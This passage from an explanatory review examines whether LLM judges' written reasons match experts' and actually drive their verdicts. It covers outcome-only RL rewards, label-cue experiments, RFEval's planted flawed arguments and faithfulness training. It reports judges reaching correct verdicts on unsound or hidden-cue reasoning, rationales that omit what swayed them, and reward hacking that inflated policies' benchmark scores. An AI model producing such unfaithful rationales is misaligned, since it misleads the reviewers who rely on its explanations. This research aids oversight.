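The table shows what happened to the reasons. The creative-writing test has 207 pairs with lists by different annotators, and none of the training rewards came from it. The last row gives the share of reasons that DeepSeek-R1 labelled as praising one response without comparing it with the other.

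| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| One-sided praise | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

On a HelpSteer3 list of average length, these figures correspond to about 1.1 expert reasons before training, 0.9 after outcome-only training and 1.6 after training with the combined reward. The outcome-only judge's consistency fell more on creative writing, by 30 per cent. The combined reward prevented that loss but raised the starting score by only 0.0141, which could easily be chance with 207 pairs.

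During training, verdict accuracy followed almost the same curve under both rewards, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have seen the reasons get worse. Wang and colleagues found that the outcome-only judge cited less evidence from the responses. It relied more on remarks about style and on criticisms that sounded professional but didn't point to a specific place, such as "the code has a logical error". They suggest that careful checking is only weakly connected to the reward, so training does little to preserve it.

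### Accuracy improved too

The judges with the combined reward also gave more accurate verdicts. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts on two benchmarks from earlier sections.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, combined | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B, combined | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Wang and colleagues write that both models gained more than 7 points on JudgeBench, but the larger model gained 6.3. The 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 76.2 to 95.2 per cent on the benchmark's code items but stayed at 82.1 per cent on its mathematics items. The code percentages are consistent with a set of 42 items, so the 19-point rise probably reflects about eight verdicts.

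Better reasons may have led to better verdicts, but the combined reward also provides more training signal from the same data. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group, and this experiment sampled eight judgments per pair. If a judge gets an easy pair right 95 per cent of the time, all eight verdicts are right with probability 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66 per cent. Under the outcome-only reward, all eight then earn 1 and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The combined reward still separates the eight by their reasons. A control that shuffled the expert lists between pairs would keep those differences in reward but remove the information in the experts' reasons.

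Wang and colleagues also used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a policy for 90 steps. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy's creative-writing score rose from 41.1 per cent before training to 62.0 with the outcome-only judge and 69.1 with the other judge. On the harder general prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6, 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping confidence intervals for the two judges. Policies in the Meta and Yale experiment received inflated scores on this benchmark, although 90 steps may be too few for that kind of reward hacking to develop. Human readers would have to confirm that the seven-point lead in creative writing reflects better writing.

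### Why the reasons could not be the whole reward

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the matched reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the verdict had no effect on its reward. If R(r) is the reward for the reasons r, the average push on the verdict is

$$\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,R(r)\sum_v p(v \mid x,r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v \mid x,r) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,R(r)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_v p(v \mid x,r) = 0,$$

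since the probabilities of the verdicts always add up to 1. Training that changes how the judge writes reasons also changes the weights it uses for verdicts, and nothing corrects the verdicts if they drift.

The experts' lists of faults do not determine the verdict on their own either. In the advertising example, the experts listed three faults in A and one in B. In another pair, about the plot of a television series, they preferred the first response even though it also contained irrelevant information. A judge that learns to list faults in both responses still has to learn which faults matter more.

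### What the match misses

One-sided praise nearly disappeared, but this may not be an improvement, because the HelpSteer3 lists contain only faults. Praise could rarely earn credit, so the combined reward would have suppressed it even when it was accurate and relevant. For the same reason, a judge might lose credit by writing "B includes the product name" instead of "A omits the product name".

A published case about a move list for a video-game character shows the problem. MetaJudge credited the untrained judge for citing the better response's section on "Unique Abilities". It gave the outcome-only judge no credit for making the same point more vaguely, by saying that this response included all the required sections. The outcome-only judge also correctly pointed out that the other response misspelled the character's name, Valencia, as "Valcia", but the experts hadn't listed that mistake,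 so the judge scored 0 for the pair.

The creative-writing lists include strengths, such as the clear structure of a popular science article, so they help to distinguish a change of wording from a loss of substance. Outcome-only training lowered consistency on these lists too, so the ban on praise cannot explain the whole decline. The ban had taught the judge to look only for faults, which may explain why the combined reward helped so much less on creative writing.

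A language model matches the judges' reasons to the experts' reasons, which adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues scored the same judges with a Qwen3 model and with DeepSeek-R1, and the results were nearly identical (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). But both models could accept the same loose matches. In a case about a Python conversion tool, the experts objected that one response's method did not target the imports the user wanted to avoid. The judge wrote that the response did not mention adjusting imports by hand, and the matching model counted this as the same objection.

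Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checked this kind of matching against human labels, though on only 49 critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's main arguments with those in a human critique, it told sound critiques from unsound ones with 91.8 per cent accuracy. Without the human critique, its accuracy was 73.5 per cent. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 85.7 per cent with the human critique and 49.0 per cent without it. Both models were much better at comparing reasons with a reference than at recognizing bad reasons unaided, which fits Rao's finding that a model checker missed most of the flawed mathematics.

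Even if a judge's reasons matched the experts' perfectly, that would not prove the reasons are faithful. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that they require a judge's reasons to necessitate its verdict, but their reward checks the reasons and the verdict separately and multiplies the results. A judge that always preferred the longer response could therefore get the full reward whenever that response was the correct choice, as long as it listed the faults the experts found. Detecting this would require an experiment on the judge.

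### A second measurement with different reference reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *R-Align* with Qwen3 judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons missed the decisive point, and called it spurious correctness. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

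Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3 it combined the human annotators' comments, and for datasets without comments it wrote an argument for the label it was given. Gemini also checked whether each judge's reasons agreed with the reference. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons, so lower is better. The combined reward was 1 if both the verdict and the reasons passed, and 0 otherwise.

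| Judge and test set | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Outcome-only training clearly made the larger judge's reasons worse on all three test sets but hardly changed the smaller judge's. Rewarding only the verdict can therefore make reasons worse, but does not always do so. The combined reward helped more consistently, reducing unsound reasons in every row. Some of that reduction may reflect agreement with Gemini in particular. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, only 5.6 per cent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts failed its own test, compared with 11.7 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning.

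Lai and colleagues also found a link between unsound reasons and bad policy training. RRM-32B, a public reasoning judge, and the untrained Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent. But 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on independent tests while its reward kept rising, and one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't establish that unsound reasons were the cause. If they were, that would help explain why agreement on fixed tests was a poor guide in the Meta and Yale experiment. When Lai and colleagues tested that experiment's gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, it gave unsound reasons for 37.9 per cent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts.

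"Spurious correctness" is also a better name for the fault than "deceptive alignment", the term Wang, Liu and colleagues use. Their term comes from writing about AI systems that might behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later, which the experiment did not test for. A judge can drift toward shallow reasons simply because the reward does not depend on them, without any intent to deceive.

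### What follows for rejection sampling

These judges learned by reinforcement learning, so applying the findings to rejection sampling is an inference. The rejection-sampling filter also checks only the verdict, so it too can miss bad reasoning behind a right verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to the judge having only two options, and report that right answers with invalid reasoning are very rare in mathematics. They probably overstate the difference between judging and mathematics, because they used Gemini to check the reasoning, and the mathematicians in the study by Rao and colleagues found many such answers.

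However, a single round of filtering can't do as much damage as a long training run. Suppose 18 per cent of a teacher's rationales consist of one-sided praise and 75 per cent of all its rationales reach the right verdict. Even if all the one-sided rationales passed the filter, they would make up only 24 per cent (0.18/0.75) of those kept, so the filter alone could not raise their share to 62 per cent.

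The danger grows when a judge trains repeatedly on its own filtered rationales, as in STaR. If rationales with one-sided praise pass the filter 80 per cent of the time and others pass 70 per cent of the time, each round multiplies the odds of one-sided praise by 0.8/0.7. The share of rationales with such praise would rise from 18 to 62 per cent in about fifteen rounds, assuming that the judge reproduces its training texts in the proportions it saw. Reinforcement learning makes hundreds of small updates, so even a slight advantage for superficial reasons can accumulate. A developer who filters once should worry mainly about the teacher's bad reasons, while one who repeats the cycle should also check whether the reasons are changing.

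Checking a judge's reasons requires reference reasons, which most preference datasets lack. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, then used it to reward judgments on pairs that had only labels. They kept updating this model as the judge changed, and report results comparable to those with human critiques for every pair. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from human critiques and applies them to label-only data, with gains on seven benchmarks. Both methods still start from human explanations. Lai and colleagues needed none for their label-only data, but relied on Gemini instead of experts to determine what counted as a good reason.

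### When rewarding verdicts improved the reasons

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in judges of recorded speech. Their judge takes an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Most of the Japanese versions are synthetic. The judge picks the better version overall and compares the two on five dimensions: speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects. It also writes a description of the audio to support each verdict.

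The 7-billion-parameter student first imitated 7,840 judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had given Gemini acoustic measurements calibrated on about 300 human-labelled comparisons. In a single-run check, a student that imitated only the verdicts and one that also imitated the rationales were both 70.69 per cent accurate overall.

The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that didn't depend on the text of its rationales. It gained 1 point if its overall verdict was right and lost 1 point if it was wrong. When the verdict was right, the reward also included 0.3 times the average score on the dimensions, excluding those labelled as ties. Overall accuracy rose from 69.5 to 71.8 per cent.

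Japanese-speaking listeners then compared rationales from before and after this training, only in cases where both judges gave the same overall verdict. When asked which rationale cited more accurate and specific audible evidence, they chose the later judge's in 11 of 28 judgments and the earlier judge's in 1, and saw no meaningful difference in the other 16. An 11 to 1 split would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006), but this was one of five questions. Listeners who saw the same comparison twice also gave the same answer only 41 to 64 per cent of the time on the four specific criteria.

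One difference from the Qwen experiment is that this judge also gave verdicts on separate dimensions, such as timing. Unlike a bare verdict that response B is better, a verdict that B has better timing is already part of a reason. When the overall verdict and three dimension verdicts must all be right, a guess succeeds one time in 16 instead of one in two. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the judge's verdicts on the dimensions became less accurate. Their average F1 score against human labels fell from 52.4 to 47.6 per cent, apparently because the reward ignored ties.

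The two experiments also measured different things. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared a judge's reasons with lists that experts had produced independently. The listeners in the speech experiment saw both rationales and picked one, so they could choose a detailed description even if it missed the difference that mattered. Similarly, when the listeners compared two other judges, they preferred the evidence in the longer rationales by 13 to 2, but Huo and colleagues found this advantage mainly in cases where at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

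The training differed too. The speech judge was first trained on thousands of examples of localized evidence, and its prompt required a concrete audible observation on every dimension. Reinforcement learning then used only 651 labelled comparisons and at most 300 updates, which may have been too few to make the judge stop citing such evidence. In a better comparison, listeners would write down the differences they hear before seeing any rationale. Researchers could then check those lists against the rationales of two speech judges, one rewarded only for the overall verdict and the other for the dimensions as well.

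## Does the verdict depend on the stated reasons: experiments that change the cues

A judge can give the same reasons as an expert without having used them to reach its verdict, and checking that the reasons support the verdict will not reveal this. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a given criterion. The judges wrote a short critique either before or after the verdict, and gpt-oss-120b checked whether the critique supported the verdict. Critiques written after the verdict could not have influenced it, yet in seven of eight settings they supported it more often than critiques written before it.

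Experiments that change one thing at a time can show what a verdict depends on. Some add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a label naming the author of each text, and others alter the rationale.

### The same texts under different labels

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels change a judge's choice between two summaries. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people compared a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties, so a judge had little reason to prefer either text.

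The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the document. The researchers used five conditions.

| Labels shown | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|
| None | The judge's preference between the texts themselves |
| True | The effect of naming the source |
| Swapped | Whether the judge follows the label, in which case its preference should reverse |
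| Placebo | The reaction to a credible badge that carries no information |
| Swapped, then true | Whether the judge drops its verdict when the label is corrected |

"True" is a loose name here, since the same model wrote both summaries and one label was therefore always false.

A judge is cue-invariant if its verdict v depends on the texts X but not on the cue C, so that p(v | X, C) = p(v | X). The researchers measured departures from this by the change in how often the judge chose the candidate that the label favored,

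$$S = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{label}}(\text{favored}) - p_{\text{none}}(\text{favored})\big).$$

They also divided S by the total movement toward either candidate or toward a tie. This fraction can be misleading when the total movement is very small. With one of the remedies described below, Qwen's choices shifted by 0.010 toward the favored candidate and 0.003 the other way, which gives a fraction of 0.77.

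The judges, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared 1,000 pairs per condition. The table shows how many times they chose candidate 1, which the true labels attribute to a language model, when asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation.

| Judge | No label | True | Swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
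| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels had a large effect on these near-equal pairs. Three judges went from an almost even split to choosing candidate 1 every time. The placebo also shifted all five judges' choices, although Qwen's shifted toward candidate 2.

It is less clear that the judges followed what the labels meant. If they had, swapping the labels should have made them prefer candidate 2, but all five still preferred candidate 1. They may have been reacting to the presence of labels rather than their content. The paper's figures for this condition also conflict. In the counts above, Gemma moved toward candidate 1, but a separate table lists a move of 24 percentage points toward candidate 2.

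The effect disappeared when the two summaries were identical. The judges then called a tie 976 to 987 times in 1,000, even though the labels differed. Tapwal and colleagues do not name the prompt for this check, and with the direct prompt the judges never called a tie in any other condition. On this evidence, labels can decide a choice between similar texts but do not lead a judge to choose between identical ones.

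When the researchers corrected swapped labels after the verdict, the judges changed between 76 and 85 per cent of their verdicts. Mistral changed 76 per cent, even though it had chosen candidate 1 every time, whether the labels it first saw were swapped or true. Its changes are therefore hard to explain as following the new labels. Perhaps it took the correction as a hint that its answer was wrong. Showing the judge the same labels again, with no correction, would test this.

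### Measuring changes in the explanation

The researchers also looked at pairs where the verdict was the same with and without labels and asked whether the explanation had changed. They turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning, and defined the drift between explanations a and b as

$$\delta(a,b) = \frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}.$$

Drift ranges from 0, when the vectors point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. Tapwal and colleagues report average drifts of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

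These values are implausible. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, but even unrelated texts usually have a cosine around zero or above. Two explanations of the same comparison should be much more similar than unrelated texts, so the researchers may have used a different formula from the one they printed. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's phrasing, so a sound measurement would also need a control, such as the drift after a harmless rewording of the prompt.

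Another measure gave an explanation 1 point if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label and 0 if it was closer to that of the opposite label. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. Explanations that lean neither way should average about 0.5, so these scores do not show that the explanations leaned toward the favored labels, and the experiment is much better evidence about verdicts than about rationales.

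### Fixed criteria and evidence before preference

Tapwal and colleagues tried two prompts as remedies. In the first, they told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, called Proof-Before-Preference, they had the judge write notes on the same criteria and support each note with a quotation or reference. The judge then had to score both summaries from these notes alone, without editing them, before ranking the summaries.

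The table shows how many more times in 1,000 each judge chose candidate 1 with true labels than with no labels, calculated from the raw counts.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Fixed criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +460 | +583 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +390 | +550 | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | +450 | +714 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +290 | +699 | +10 |
| Zephyr 7B | +490 | +663 | +1 |

Fixed criteria appear to have made the problem worse, but the comparison is a little unfair. Without labels, judges with fixed criteria called a tie on 710 to 840 pairs and chose candidate 1 on at most 206, so their candidate 1 count could rise much further than that of judges that began near 500. With true labels, four of the five still chose candidate 1 less often than they did under the direct prompt. The fixed criteria did not keep the number of ties from falling, to between 76 and 215.

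Writing down the evidence first nearly eliminated the effect. It also cut the share of verdicts that changed after a label correction to between 5 and 22 per cent. In separate tests, one summary was longer or sounded more confident than the other but had the same content. Verdicts shifted toward that summary by at most 2 percentage points when the judge wrote down the evidence first, compared with 4 to 11 for the direct prompt and 8 to 14 for fixed criteria.

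Most of this stability comes from ties, which the evidence-first judges called on at least 816 of 1,000 pairs in every condition. A tie is the right answer for near-equal summaries, but a judge that always called a tie would also pass this test perfectly. Gemma split its few remaining choices almost evenly, 34 to 29 without labels and 39 to 36 with true ones, which is encouraging. The method still needs a test on pairs where one summary is clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summarization and give no confidence intervals.

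### Following a cue and hiding it

Tapwal and colleagues treat cue invariance as necessary, though not sufficient, for a reliable explanation, but an explanation can be faithful without it. A judge that writes "I chose A because a language model wrote it" is following an irrelevant cue, but its explanation is faithful if that is why it chose A. Cue invariance doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a judge can ignore every label and still write rationales that play no part in its verdicts.

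Their formula for faithfulness has a related problem. It requires that p(v | X, e) = p(v | X), so learning the explanation e must not change the probability of the verdict v. The first judge of the planet question fails this test because its probability of verdict A is 0.78 overall and 0.95 after the sound rationale. The second judge passes because its rationales have no effect, so the formula favors the wrong judge when it is applied to judges that reason before deciding.

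A rationale is unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that models' answers followed hidden cues that their written reasoning omitted. Counting how often an explanation mentioned the label would have been a more direct test than drift, but Tapwal and colleagues did not do this.

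### Putting a flawed argument into the reasoning

The other kind of experiment goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning or cut it short and checked whether the answer changed. This test would distinguish the two judges of the planet question, because only the first judge's verdict depends on its rationale.

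*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied this idea to 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of each tested model's thinking, let the model continue, and compared the result with its normal output. *RFEval* tests general reasoning models, not distilled judges, but one of its seven tasks, deciding whether a scientific paper is acceptable, is close to judging.

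To count as faithful, a model had to meet two requirements. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to take the same position as each other, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model pointed out the specific mistake that made it change position. Second, the planted argument had to change the position of either the reasoning or the answer. The researchers included only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original position, since otherwise no change would be expected.

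By this standard, 49.7 per cent of the outputs were unfaithful. Scores ranged from 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, since gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5 per cent and gpt-oss-20b scored 32.1 per cent. Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument. The gpt-oss models often dropped the argument with no explanation of what was wrong with it. The Qwen models and those trained on R1's reasoning more often gave an answer that did not fit the reasoning before it.

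Calling these scores "faithful" makes some of them sound better than they are. Under the formula, a model that openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. In paper review, the verdict is yes or no and the planted argument always supports the wrong one, so the test mainly covers papers that the model had judged correctly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.5 per cent, so it usually followed a bad argument to a wrong verdict. Its verdicts clearly depended on its reasoning, but a developer would not want a judge that is so easily misled.

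### Accuracy and the effect of training

Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness (95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), after accounting for differences between models and between tasks. A weak positive relation remains possible, but measuring accuracy is no substitute for testing faithfulness.

An answer can be correct or faithful to the stated reasoning without being both. A model may reason its way to B, then answer A without explanation and be right. A rejection-sampling filter would keep that output, but it would discard one that follows its reasoning exactly and is wrong because the reasoning contains an error.

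The researchers also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that differ mainly in their later training. The figures are percentages of faithful outputs.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

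Fine-tuning barely changed MiMo's score. Olmo's drop of 4.5 points is hard to interpret because the base model was tested on a much smaller share of the problems. Adding reinforcement learning lowered both models' scores by more than 10 points, and the shares of problems tested before and after were similar. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer but not on whether these fit the reasoning.

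This agrees with the Qwen team's finding that outcome-only training moved a judge's reasons away from the experts'. But reinforcement learning on its own barely lowered MiMo's score. Some of the drop might also reflect better resistance to bad arguments. A model trained to get answers right may learn to recover from a planted error, and RFEval counts that as a failure even if the model explains the recovery. Reporting explained and unexplained recoveries separately would show how much of the decline is a real loss.

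### Can a student inherit faithfulness?

Distillation trains a student on its teacher's text, but the student may produce that text by a different process. The training data for a filtered judge make this problem worse, because the student can fit them perfectly without using its rationales to reach its verdicts.

Suppose the first judge of the planet question is the teacher. Without a filter, its samples include both verdicts. A student that ignores the rationale does best by always giving A a probability of 0.78, which results in an average loss of 0.53 on the verdict (using natural logarithms). A student that reads the rationale can lower this loss to 0.22, so training rewards reading it. After rejection sampling, every surviving rationale ends in A. The student that reads the rationale can now reach a loss of zero, but so can the student that ignores it, by learning that the answer to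 this question is A.

Rejection sampling therefore removes the examples that would teach a student to base its verdict on its rationale. Students may learn to do so anyway, because a verdict is often easier to predict from the rationale than from the question. This suggests that a student will rely on its rationale most when it cannot judge the item directly.

No one appears to have published a test that edits the rationales of a distilled judge. The closest results are RFEval's scores for four general models trained on R1's reasoning, which lie between 56.5 and 64.2 per cent. RFEval did not test R1 itself, so these scores cannot show whether the four models inherited anything from it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how unstable verdicts are, and reports 0.530 for the base model Qwen2.5-3B and 0.245 for the fine-tuned judge M-Prometheus-3B. A judge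 can become more stable for many reasons, including ignoring its own rationale.

Some of a teacher's processing does seem to carry over to the student. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. After training, its attention to the sentences in 128 traces matched the teacher's more closely. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that a teacher and a student, before and after training, assign to each step of a new solution. The trained students produced steps characteristic of the teacher even on unfamiliar problems.

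Neither result shows that these steps determine the answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning before and after distillation, cites earlier experiments in which students improved even when the training rationales were shuffled or cut down to a few key words, so those students improved without learning a coherent argument. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also warns that a student can perform well while its predictions differ substantially from its teacher's.

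A more direct comparison would change the activations inside a teacher and its student and test whether their verdicts shift in the same way. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) changes activations in 41 judges to find where in the network a verdict can first be altered, but it does not compare teachers with students or test written reasons.

### Training the verdict to follow the rationale

The missing examples can be added deliberately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, did this for question answering, with a 20-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher wrote a rationale for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The student learned the first as usual. It then received the second rationale r′ and had to produce the wrong answer a′, with the loss

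$$L_{\text{altered}} = -\log p(a' \mid q, r').$$

The same question led to different answers depending on the rationale, so the student could no longer answer correctly from the question alone. A keyword in the prompt marked the altered examples so that the student would not learn the wrong answers as facts. In principle, the student could then ignore its rationale whenever the keyword was absent.

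Wang and colleagues also wanted the teacher's rationales to support their answers. In a sample of 100 rationales by GPT-3, they found that 37 per cent did not justify the answer. Their remedy chose each next token t by

$$\log p(t \mid a^*) + \log \frac{p(t \mid a^*)}{p(t \mid a')},$$

where every probability is also conditional on the question and the preceding text, a* is the right answer and a′ a wrong one. The second term favors words that are more likely when the teacher is defending the right answer. The formula for ranking rationales in *GRAM-R²* lacks such a comparison. Annotators judged that 63 per cent of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48 per cent with ordinary decoding, although their agreement with each other was only fair.

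To test the students, the researchers replaced half the tokens in each rationale with random ones. On CommonsenseQA, a student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, so it had largely ignored them. Students trained on altered rationales lost more accuracy from this damage and gained more from improved rationales, so their answers depended more on what they had written. Their normal accuracy was about the same as the other students'.

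Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, apparently because they could answer more questions without their rationales. A developer who replaces a small judge with a larger one may therefore get better verdicts but less faithful reasons.

Later methods train models to make their answers depend on their reasoning. Akter (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, makes small changes to a model's own reasoning, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and trains the model to change its answer in response. This adds 8.7 per cent overhead to training. *LIFT* (2025) scores each step by how much the log-probability of the answer falls when that step is changed, then fine-tunes the model to increase the score. *CASE* (2026) trains on altered reasoning and also on misleading or empty instructions, so that the model must draw its answer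 from the reasoning. Its faithfulness scores were on average 37 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of the strongest alternatives, and its accuracy remained competitive.

A developer could adapt this training to a judge by pairing the same two responses with an argument for A and an argument for B. That judge would follow its rationale, even a mistaken one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* teaches student models to correct faulty rationales, which is nearly the opposite skill. A good judge needs both skills, since its verdict should depend on its reasons and it should still notice when one is false.

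Making the verdict follow the rationale does not ensure that the rationale mentions what produced it, such as a habit of faulting whichever response comes second. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to changed prompts. Such predictions are easier when the rationale mentions a cue's influence. The training improved the second model's accuracy by 35 percentage points when the changes involved cues, but by only 2 points for general changes to the prompt. The improvement did not extend from cues that encourage an answer to cues that discourage one.

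### What a rationale does for a human reviewer

A faithful rationale can help a reviewer find wrong verdicts. When the first planet judge writes the unsound rationale, its verdict is wrong 90 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent overall, so a reviewer who recognizes the bad reasoning has strong reason to check the verdict. The second judge is wrong 22 per cent of the time whatever it writes, so spotting a flaw in its rationale doesn't help a reviewer tell whether its verdict is wrong.

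This benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the flaw. Han and colleagues warn that a convincing but unfaithful rationale may lead people to rely too much on a model, but RFEval did not measure this. Tapwal and colleagues did not show their judges' explanations to people who had to accept or reject the verdicts. The annotators in the *SCOTT* experiment rated whether rationales supported correct answers, which is a different task from catching wrong answers.

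A controlled study would randomly assign reviewers to see either the verdict alone or the verdict with its rationale, then count how many wrong verdicts they catch and how many right ones they overturn. In an invented example, a judge gives 900 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones. Reviewers who see only the verdicts catch 40 of the wrong ones and overturn 45 right ones, so 895 final decisions are correct. Reviewers who also read the rationales catch only 25 wrong verdicts but overturn just 9 right ones, so 916 final decisions are correct. The rationales make reviewers more trusting, which raises overall accuracy but lets 15 more of the judge's mistakes through.
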